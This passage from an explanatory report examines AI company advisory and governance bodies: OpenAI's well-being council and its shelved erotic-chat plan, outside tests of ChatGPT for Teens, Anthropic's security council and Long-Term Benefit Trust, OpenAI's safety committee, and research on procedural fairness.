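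The consultation did not win over the campaigners who took part. In August 2025, a few weeks after the report, Aguilar was still demanding "a seat at the table" for the public, in a statement published by Encode AI, another participant. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal that had let the restructuring proceed, according to the Economic Security Project. Two months later Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on the US financial regulator to step in as well. The commission had consulted both Aguilar's organisation and TechEquity, which Catherine Bracy runs, but the two still preferred to appeal to officials who could compel OpenAI to act.

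A temporary commission can attract prominent people who would not commit to years on a standing panel, and its members do not have to worry about being reappointed. But unlike DeepMind's health reviewers, it cannot return a year later to check whether the company has followed its advice. OpenAI's commission wanted an independent public report card after a year but did not say who should write it.

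## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chats

Three months after its nonprofit commission reported, OpenAI announced a standing advisory panel, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its eight members were to advise on how ChatGPT affects its users, including teenagers. By January 2026, they unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI had decided to go ahead despite their reservations but shelved the plan in March.

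### Eight advisers and their terms

OpenAI first described the council on 2 September 2025, in the post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The council would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions" and help design safeguards such as parental controls. According to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 16-year-old Adam Raine had killed himself in April 2025, and his parents alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had enabled him.

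The company named the council's eight members on 14 October, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them. Most were academics who study technology and mental health, such as the psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford. Mathilde Cerioli came from everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI, and Robert Ross had already advised OpenAI's nonprofit commission.

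According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members had met in person the week before and would hold recurring meetings with the teams they advised. The topics would include how AI should behave in sensitive situations and what guardrails it needs. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and the announcement did not promise the members a right to publish, access to the board of directors or a reply to their recommendations.

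OpenAI gave one example of advice it had used. Before formally setting up the council, it consulted individual members about parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in distress. According to OpenAI, the members helped decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents, and their feedback made the wording of the alerts more caring and respectful. OpenAI's account does not include earlier drafts for outsiders to compare, but there is little reason to doubt it because the claim is modest and concerns a specific feature.

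The council's membership drew criticism at once. Ars Technica headlined its article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The omission was surprising, given the Raine case. OpenAI also worked with a network of more than 250 doctors, some experienced in crisis intervention, who helped to test ChatGPT's responses. However, the council was supposed to advise on the company's broader approach, and a suicide prevention specialist would have been useful there too.

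A copy of OpenAI's announcement stored in June 2026 names only six members, leaving out two previously listed members, Przybylski and Sara Johansen of Stanford. By August, Johansen was head of mental health and well-being product policy at OpenAI, according to the company's post *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). OpenAI gave no date or reason for the move in that post, and the shortened list comes with no explanation of Przybylski's absence, so it is unclear whether either change was related to the dispute over erotic chats. An adviser who joins the staff may gain more say in daily decisions, but this leaves the panel with one fewer outsider.

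### From promise to pause

On the day OpenAI named the council, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, starting in December. The council as a body probably had no say in this. According to the Ars Technica article, it had met only once, to introduce its members to product teams.

Members later objected strongly, but OpenAI decided to proceed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting in January 2026 at which the members were furious and unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating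 a "sexy suicide coach". The members could at least object before the company made its decision, unlike Axon's panel in the case of drones in schools.

Some OpenAI staff also opposed the plan. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, told colleagues she was against it, Futurism reports. OpenAI fired her early in 2026 over an allegation that she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company denied that her departure was related to any issue she had raised.

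OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 7 March The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI delays adult mode for ChatGPT as core features take priority* (2026) reported a second postponement. The company said it was giving priority to other products, while people who spoke to the Journal partly blamed internal concerns and technical problems. OpenAI still intended to release the feature. The Journal reported on the January meeting soon after this second delay.

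On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely (Reuters, in The Star, *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says*, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. When Agence France-Presse asked for comment, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" (The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

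### How many minors might have got through

Adult mode depended on telling adults from children, and OpenAI planned to do this mainly with software that estimates a user's age. The software uses signals such as how old the account is, when the person is active and which topics they discuss. The Journal's sources said that at one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week.

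Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million minors whom the software would have treated as adults in a given week. This is a rough upper limit on how many would have had erotic chats, because many would never have asked for one and OpenAI might have improved the software before the launch. The number could still have been higher, because teenagers who deliberately pose as adults may be harder to detect than average and some could borrow a parent's account. More minors also use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week.

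Accounts of the Financial Times report give slightly different error rates. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the rate at about one user in ten, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* puts it at more than 10%. A rate for all users would also count adults the software mistook for children, so it can't simply replace the 12% in the calculation.

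A stricter cut-off would let fewer minors through but misclassify more adults, who would then have to prove their age to an outside identity service. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the software performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be completely foolproof. That is true, but an error rate that is acceptable for a homework tool may be far too high for sexual content, particularly with so many young users.

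### Treating adults like adults

Altman presented the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI officials said they were uncomfortable banning sexual content for adults. Some employees worried that blocking erotica relied on much the same logic once used to ban other taboo subjects, such as LGBT content.

OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, which was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Its spokeswoman described the planned content as smut rather than pornography. The company said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. It had also prepared to monitor the feature's long-term effects, good and bad.

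Respect for adults' choices is a good argument against banning erotic chats on grounds of taste. It doesn't address the objection about minors, and it only partly addresses the one about dependence. Adults are free to take risks, but some ChatGPT users are isolated or ill, and a company that profits from longer conversations is badly placed to judge when they have become too attached. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue, and a specialist quoted in *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) thought it would bring OpenAI "quick money".

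### What changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI dropped its plan for erotic chats after the council clearly objected, but that sequence alone is not good evidence that the council influenced the decision. OpenAI did not change course after the January meeting, and in early March it still meant to launch. By then, several other pressures had grown.

Investors probably had the most influence on OpenAI's decision about erotic chats. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times' sources, reports that some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to heise online's summary of the newspaper's report, investors' criticism and internal resistance were the decisive factors. At least one person reportedly left the company over the plan, and Business Today (2026) reports that staff had debated scrapping the feature. OpenAI was also abandoning side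 projects in general, and closed its video generator, Sora, the same week.

Technical problems also made the plan less attractive. Engineers had trained ChatGPT's models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data that included explicit material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. These problems gave OpenAI a reason to delay the launch regardless of the council's advice.

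The council's warnings were not new to management either. In 2021 OpenAI had found that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on its models, sometimes steered players into violent sexual themes they had not asked for. It removed the game and banned erotica later that year, partly because staff feared that erotic use would crowd out all other uses. In documents the Journal reviewed, employees had listed compulsive use and emotional overreliance among the risks of adult mode. The council members could add the authority of specialists to these concerns, but probably little new information.

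OpenAI said it paused the launch because it needed to study emotional attachment. This was one of the council's two main objections, which is one sign that the substance of its advice mattered. OpenAI may have taken this reason from the council, its staff or the lawsuits, or may have chosen it because it sounded more dignified than investors' doubts. The council probably strengthened a case that others were already making, but its advice alone would probably not have stopped the launch.

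### Advice that reaches the press

The council's advice may have had more influence after it leaked. Investors, employees and parents could learn from the Journal's report that the members were unanimous, which only OpenAI and its advisers had known in January. Coverage of the pause also repeated the phrase "sexy suicide coach". The leak came too late to explain the delay of early March, but shortly before the indefinite pause, and could have contributed to it.

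Publicity also made the advice riskier to ignore. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. If adult mode had harmed someone, lawyers could have pointed out that the company's own experts had warned against it. Private advice might come out in a lawsuit years later, but a newspaper report lets investors learn of the warning before the launch.

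Still, leaks are a poor substitute for a right to publish. The Journal relied on unnamed people, who may have been members, employees or both, and readers could not see the council's full reasoning. Newspapers also tend to choose the most vivid remark, and an adviser's qualified view would have received less attention. A company that expects leaks may show its advisers less or consult them later. DeepMind's health reviewers had none of these problems because they could publish their criticism in a report under their own names.

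### ChatGPT for Teens and the outside tests

OpenAI's next major product for young people, ChatGPT for Teens, was meant to add protection. It launched on 18 August 2026 with default restrictions and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that the chatbot would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. It also promised parents with linked accounts new alerts about eating disorders.

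OpenAI credited "guidance from experts" for the principles behind these protections but did not name the council, so the council's contribution is unknown. At least one member still appeared in public with the company. Cerioli joined a discussion of teenagers and AI at an OpenAI forum on 5 October, which the company's chief global affairs officer moderated (Langreo, 2026).

Two days later an outside group published its tests. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The group, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July. After the launch it ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 different mental-health prompts called for a referral to some source of help. The results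 for those 201 were mixed:

| ChatGPT's response | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Clinicians thought much of the advice itself was sound. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play but was less careful about friendship. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same wording as before the launch. This is close to the emotional dependence the council had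 warned about in January.

The tests could not show that the new settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media acknowledged this, and also that it had not measured how closely its scorers agreed. These limits matter more for the comparison over time than for the finding that, after the launch, about a quarter of the prompts that called for help received no referral.

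The dispute was mostly about alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts take about three hours to start working on linked accounts, and told Marketplace that this could make the findings inaccurate (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who led the testing, responded on KJZZ that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

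OpenAI's objection weakens this experiment, since Common Sense Media did not report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. The accounts with the longest histories had also been linked for longest, which could explain the alerts that the group attributed to a long history of worrying conversations. But the objection can't explain why one account, tested over several weeks before the launch, produced only two alerts, one of them three days late, in response to 541 prompts that called for help. It also has no bearing on the missing hotlines or the friendly tone.

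Another test found the same weakness in age detection that had troubled adult mode. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed puberty and schoolwork and sometimes gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A test of a few new accounts can't produce an error rate comparable to the 12%, but it does show that a child who registers as an adult may keep adult access even after telling the chatbot their real age.

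The testers also have a financial link to OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation helps to fund the institute that ran the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings. If the money had any effect, it would probably have softened the verdict, so it is a weak reason to dismiss such a harsh one. The institute has a stricter rule for its own advisers, excluding anyone currently employed by or affiliated with its funders, according to TEACH Magazine.

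### What advisers and testers can each find out

No outside group could have tested adult mode, because OpenAI never released it. The council could object while the product was still a plan, which is the main advantage advisers have over testers. Advisers may also see internal figures. The 12% error rate became public only through a leak. In August 2026, Engadget quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complaining that OpenAI had still not published error rates for its age software.

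Testers are better than advisers at finding out whether a finished product works. Members of the council had advised on the wording of the parental alerts, but when Common Sense Media later tested the alerts, they seldom arrived. Those that did arrive did not give the time of the conversation. Advisers who discuss a feature in a meeting will not discover such problems unless the company runs similar tests and shows them the results. Testers, however, can only guess why an alert failed. The software may have missed the message, or an employee reviewing the flagged conversation may have decided not to notify the parent.

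Published tests also let both sides argue over evidence. OpenAI could challenge the timing of the alert experiment, Common Sense Media could recheck its accounts, and readers could judge the exchange. OpenAI made one small, visible change because of the review, updating a help page to mention the three-hour wait. It did not accept the overall verdict, and Common Sense Media had no more power than the council to make it do so.

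The group asked OpenAI, among other things, to give independent testers access to products before release and to share the results of its internal safety assessments. Testers would then see problems almost as early as the council does. They might publish bad results just before a launch, so OpenAI would probably ask for confidentiality until the product came out. Even with that restriction, testers could have measured the age software's failure rate before adult mode reached any users. But if OpenAI had then cancelled the feature, the public might never have seen the results.

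## Advisory councils and bodies with formal power at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic takes advice on government work from a council of former senators and officials. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can elect and remove company directors. None of the advisory panels at Google, Axon, Meta or OpenAI had that power. OpenAI's main safety body is a board committee of the nonprofit that controls the company.

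### Former officials as advisers

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025 with eleven members and promised to add more. The members included Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former senators from the two main parties, a former deputy director of the CIA, and a former acting secretary of defense. Two others had run the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, one under Donald Trump and one under Joe Biden.

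According to Anthropic (2025), the members would help it "identify and develop high-impact applications" in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. They would also deepen its partnerships with government and support industry standards for responsible use. Anthropic already had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and models built only for national security customers. The company did not say in the announcement whether it would pay the members, whom they would report to or whether they could publish their advice.

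The members know how defence and intelligence agencies work, but most have left government and cannot speak for it. They also do not represent the people whom military or intelligence uses of Claude might harm, since Anthropic chose nobody from a civil liberties or human rights group. Some members have other interests in the same field. Blunt is on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company, and former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan is on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Two other members serve on a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. Anthropic disclosed these roles but did not explain how members would handle conflicts of interest.

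Members of a panel like this can still criticize the company. A former head of the nuclear weapons agency could tell Anthropic that its safeguards on weapons information are too weak, and management would probably listen. But Anthropic mainly asked for help finding uses and partners, and people with so many contacts in Washington are just as useful for making the company's case to the government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in national security work. The charge of ethics washing does not fit well, because Anthropic never presented the council as a check on the company's conduct.

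In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a standoff over limits on military use, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court, according to Business Standard. Former defence officials could help a company set such limits or defend them to the government. The council's published purpose fits the second task better. Anthropic mentioned standards for "responsible national security applications" but gave the members no part in deciding which uses to refuse.

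One of the eleven was Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security. Anthropic had already announced his appointment to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he both helps the company find work in government and belongs to the body that elects some of its directors.

### How appointment power works

Shareholders, who have money at stake, normally elect a company's directors. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company, so it created a trust, which its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as "a different kind of stockholder".

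In 2023, Anthropic created Class T stock and gave it to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would at first choose one of the five directors and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven members, and the trust can appoint four of them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

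The trustees also advise the directors and management on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. If management ignores the advice, the trustees can't enforce it directly. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to replace directors until most of the board was willing to act.

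That process is slow and conspicuous, so it suits a lasting disagreement about the company's direction better than an argument about next week's release. It affects everyday decisions indirectly, because a director who might lose their seat has a reason to consider the trustees' views long before a vote. Anthropic expected the trust to work in roughly this way, by giving leaders an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first.

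### Information, money and successors

Trustees can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose, and the company must give them advance notice of certain major actions. Anthropic may refuse a request for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort that clearly exceeds the benefit. These terms are much better than anything Anthropic announced for its national security council. But the trustees still have to know what to ask for, and they may find it hard to challenge a refusal without seeing what the company is withholding.

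According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards, but the trustees must first consult the directors and the chief executive.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues presented as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also let a majority drop a colleague who disagrees with them, without showing misconduct. Morley and colleagues named the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders as the parties who could enforce the trust's terms. A member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected their purpose would have to persuade the company or one of those shareholders to act.

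The trust has the broad purpose of making sure that Anthropic balances profit against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). This makes it as hard for the trustees to prove that management has failed as it is for others to prove that the trustees have.

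### What the share offering changed

Early critics doubted that the trust could resist shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's detailed terms and that shareholders could apparently overrule it. Morley and colleagues had confirmed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this power a failsafe, since nobody knew how such a new arrangement would work in practice. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch" in a June article about a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which still concluded that Anthropic's structure was preferable.

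Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Before the sale, it gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of these votes and is owned by a company the founders set up.

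The trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the other three. It nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press story. The founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is a member. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

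| Directors | Who decides on their appointment |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust, with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control |

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, described to NPR a dispute that could test this arrangement. The trustees might want to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, against the founders' wishes. If the directors voted with whoever chose them, the board would split three to three, and the seventh director would decide. Neither the trust nor the founders could install or remove that person alone. So although the trust formally appoints a majority of the board, it would have a good chance of winning but no guarantee.

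*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, thought the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. His view seems about right for a disagreement over one model, but in a more serious conflict, the founders could try to get rid of the trust altogether.

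NPR reports that dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes. Under these terms, a single founder could block the dissolution. Outside investors also cannot remove the trust by themselves, which answers part of the early criticism. But Tallarita warned that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the two groups together could overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a safety decision that lowered the share price would cost them a great deal.

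Supporters of founder control can argue that it protects Anthropic's mission from investors. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which gives them less financial reason to hurry. When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that he expected the company to choose safety over money.

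But Anthropic also describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and the founders direct that work. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". The trust matters most if the founders change their minds about safety or judge wrongly, and their new powers are most likely to obstruct it in those cases.

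The trust may become more powerful when the founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the process of ending their special voting rights begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The trust would keep its appointment rights, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. But this could be many years away, and Anthropic may make its most dangerous decisions before then.

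### Three new trustees and one departure

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust. He was a former justice of the California Supreme Court and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute. In early August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His job includes managing relations with the US government, and he reports to Daniela Amodei.

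Within about seven months, Cuéllar went from helping to supervise the board to working for an executive whom the board supervises. He may well have been a demanding trustee, but trustees who can move straight into senior jobs have a reason to avoid annoying the people who might hire them. The ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. A waiting period of a year or two would help, though it would put off some candidates. Sara Johansen's move from OpenAI's well-being council to the company's staff raised a similar problem, but she had never had power over directors.

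Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2022, joined the trust in July. He has a long record of independent judgement and presumably little need of Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also expects him to contribute to its economic research, so he would both supervise the company and help it, as Fontaine does through his seat on the national security council. Working with the staff should teach trustees things they would not learn from formal reports, but it may also make it harder for them to act against people they have come to like.

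The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. He had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI until earlier that month, and in that role he helped secure its access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This is a fairly weak conflict of interest, since Stubbs was acting for a customer and had left the post. He also referred all the newspaper's questions to Anthropic, which is odder, because a trustee who is supposed to be independent of management could have answered at least some of them himself.

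Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust had four members and one vacancy after Stubbs's appointment. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Fontaine comes from national security, Bernanke from economics and Stubbs from physics. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's filing lists it first among the trustees' intended fields. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

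Trustees choose directors and do not test models, so they may need good judgement of people more than technical training. They can also ask the company for resources. But the directors may lack that training too. The Standard lists Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both bodies will need specialists to tell them whether a model is safe, and Anthropic employs many of the people who know its models best. If trustees rely only on those employees, they will have the same blind spots as management.

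### OpenAI's committee and its new member

The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the committee stayed on the Foundation's board when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and continued to oversee safety and security throughout the business.

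Committee members already belong to a board, so they don't have to persuade one from outside, as some advisers do. The OpenAI Foundation describes their role as "governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". When the Foundation announced the committee's newest member in September 2026, it did not specify which decisions about releases the committee can make alone. Even a recommendation from the committee would have influence, however, because it would go to a board that can remove the company's directors.

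The weakness is that the Foundation's board and the company's board share a chair, Bret Taylor, and nearly all their directors. If the committee objected to a decision by the company's directors, it would be appealing largely to the people who made it, though they might see the matter differently when acting for the nonprofit.

The new member, Paul Christiano, makes the overlap slightly smaller. He is a full member of the Foundation's board and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. An observer can usually read a board's papers and speak at its meetings, although a company may exclude observers from some discussions. Christiano should therefore learn of important plans while the company's directors are still debating them. He can't vote against those plans as an observer, but he can raise them with the Foundation's other directors.

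Christiano also has the technical background that Anthropic's trustees lack. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. His years at OpenAI might make him more sympathetic to former colleagues, but they should also make it harder for staff to mislead him about how a model works.

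Christiano has another possible conflict of interest because he is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations makes sense because a harsh or lenient verdict on a competitor's model could also benefit OpenAI. It protects the government's tests from the appearance of bias, but the center loses an experienced evaluator. He may still know confidential facts about other companies' models from his earlier government work, which he would have to keep from OpenAI.

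OpenAI made commitments about its governance to the two attorneys general who reviewed its reorganisation, a safeguard that Anthropic's structure apparently lacks. To weaken those commitments, OpenAI would have to deal with public officials as well as its own shareholders. The officials might agree to changes, and a commentator quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement to make it easier to sell shares to the public. On the terms that NPR describes, Anthropic's founders and shareholders could dissolve the trust without any official's approval.

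The table compares the three bodies using the terms described by Anthropic, its lawyers and the OpenAI Foundation, and press accounts of the share offering.

| | Anthropic's national security council | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members may see | Anthropic announced no right to information | Information they reasonably need and notice of major actions, though the company may withhold some material | The Foundation gave no general terms in its 2026 announcement; Christiano also observes the company's board |
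| What they can decide | Nothing; they advise | Who fills three board seats, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent | How OpenAI governs safety and security; the announcement does not set out specific powers |
| What they can publish | Anthropic announced no right to publish | Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers described a right to publish | The Foundation mentioned no right to publish |
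| Who can remove members | Presumably Anthropic, which appointed them | Fellow trustees, who can choose someone else when a one-year term ends | Presumably the Foundation's board |

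## When being consulted builds trust and when it damages it

An advisory panel can affect how much three audiences trust a company: the advisers themselves, the groups they supposedly speak for, and the wider public. Their levels of trust don't always change together. OpenAI's well-being advisers were furious in January 2026 about the plan for erotic chats, but the public didn't learn of the dispute until March. The nine members who left Axon's panel had clearly lost confidence in the company, yet people in civil liberties groups wrote to the panel's chair in support of both its work and the decision to stop.

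Research on when people think an authority has reached a decision fairly, known as procedural fairness research, helps explain how the first two audiences react. Most of it comes from courts, workplaces and university laboratories, so applying it to AI companies takes some guesswork.

### A say without a vote

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished process control in a legal dispute, the chance to present evidence and arguments, from outcome control, power over the verdict. In their simulated disputes, people preferred procedures that gave them process control and thought those procedures fairer, even when someone else decided the case. *Procedural Justice*, a handbook review by Bobocel and Gosse, reports that researchers have repeatedly replicated the result, including among people who disliked the decision. Members of an advisory panel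 are in roughly the same position, since they can present arguments but the developer decides.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to speak because it might get them a better result. If that were the only reason, consulting people after a decision would not build trust. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* with 179 undergraduates, who were given a task with a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Others could give one only afterwards, when it was too late to affect the goal, and the rest could not give one.

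Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Giving students relevant information about the task also raised the ratings.

A company that wants its advisers' trust should therefore consult them early and tell them what they need to know. But the result for the students who spoke too late is uncomfortable, because it suggests that a company can gain some goodwill by consulting people whose advice cannot change anything.

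The usual explanation is that people take a hearing as a sign of respect and of their standing in a group. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, gives an example from New Jersey. In the 1980s the state tried to relieve its courts by requiring arbitration for car accident claims worth up to $15,000, though either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because so many people took the chance of a hearing. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

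Such hearings also seem to affect what people do. In a study of arbitration in federal courts, litigants' views of the procedure's fairness were a better predictor of whether they accepted the award than its size was. The standardised coefficients, which put both factors on a common scale, were 0.47 for fairness and 0.20 for award size.

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is correlational, however, so it doesn't establish that fair procedures make an institution seem legitimate. The political scientist James Gibson argued that people who already regard an institution as legitimate are more inclined to think its procedures fair. MacCoun concluded that perceptions of fairness and legitimacy almost certainly influence each other. If so, a panel will improve a company's reputation most among people who already think well of it.

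### When a hearing makes people angrier

The psychologist Robert Folger gave process control its more common name, "voice", in 1977. Two years later he and his colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" for the extra satisfaction that voice can bring. In his experiments in the 1970s, he also found that people who had a say and still received a result they considered unfair could be less satisfied than people who had no say, which he called a frustration effect. In the 1979 work, this happened when they learned that a peer also thought the result was unfair.

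Folger later argued more generally, in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace* (1987), that people resent a result most when they can easily imagine a better one and believe that someone's improper conduct prevented it. He described an experiment in which people competed for a reward and lost under an unfair scoring procedure. Some learned that they would have lost under a fair procedure too, and others that they would have won. The second group was much more resentful, although both had faced the same unfair procedure.

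This fits the end of Axon's panel well. The members had put up with earlier rejections of their advice, but in June 2022 they believed Axon had broken its promise to consult them, and they could easily imagine a better course. An adviser who knows a company's plans in detail can often think of a better alternative. Access therefore gives advisers more reason both to trust a company that behaves well and to resent one that doesn't.

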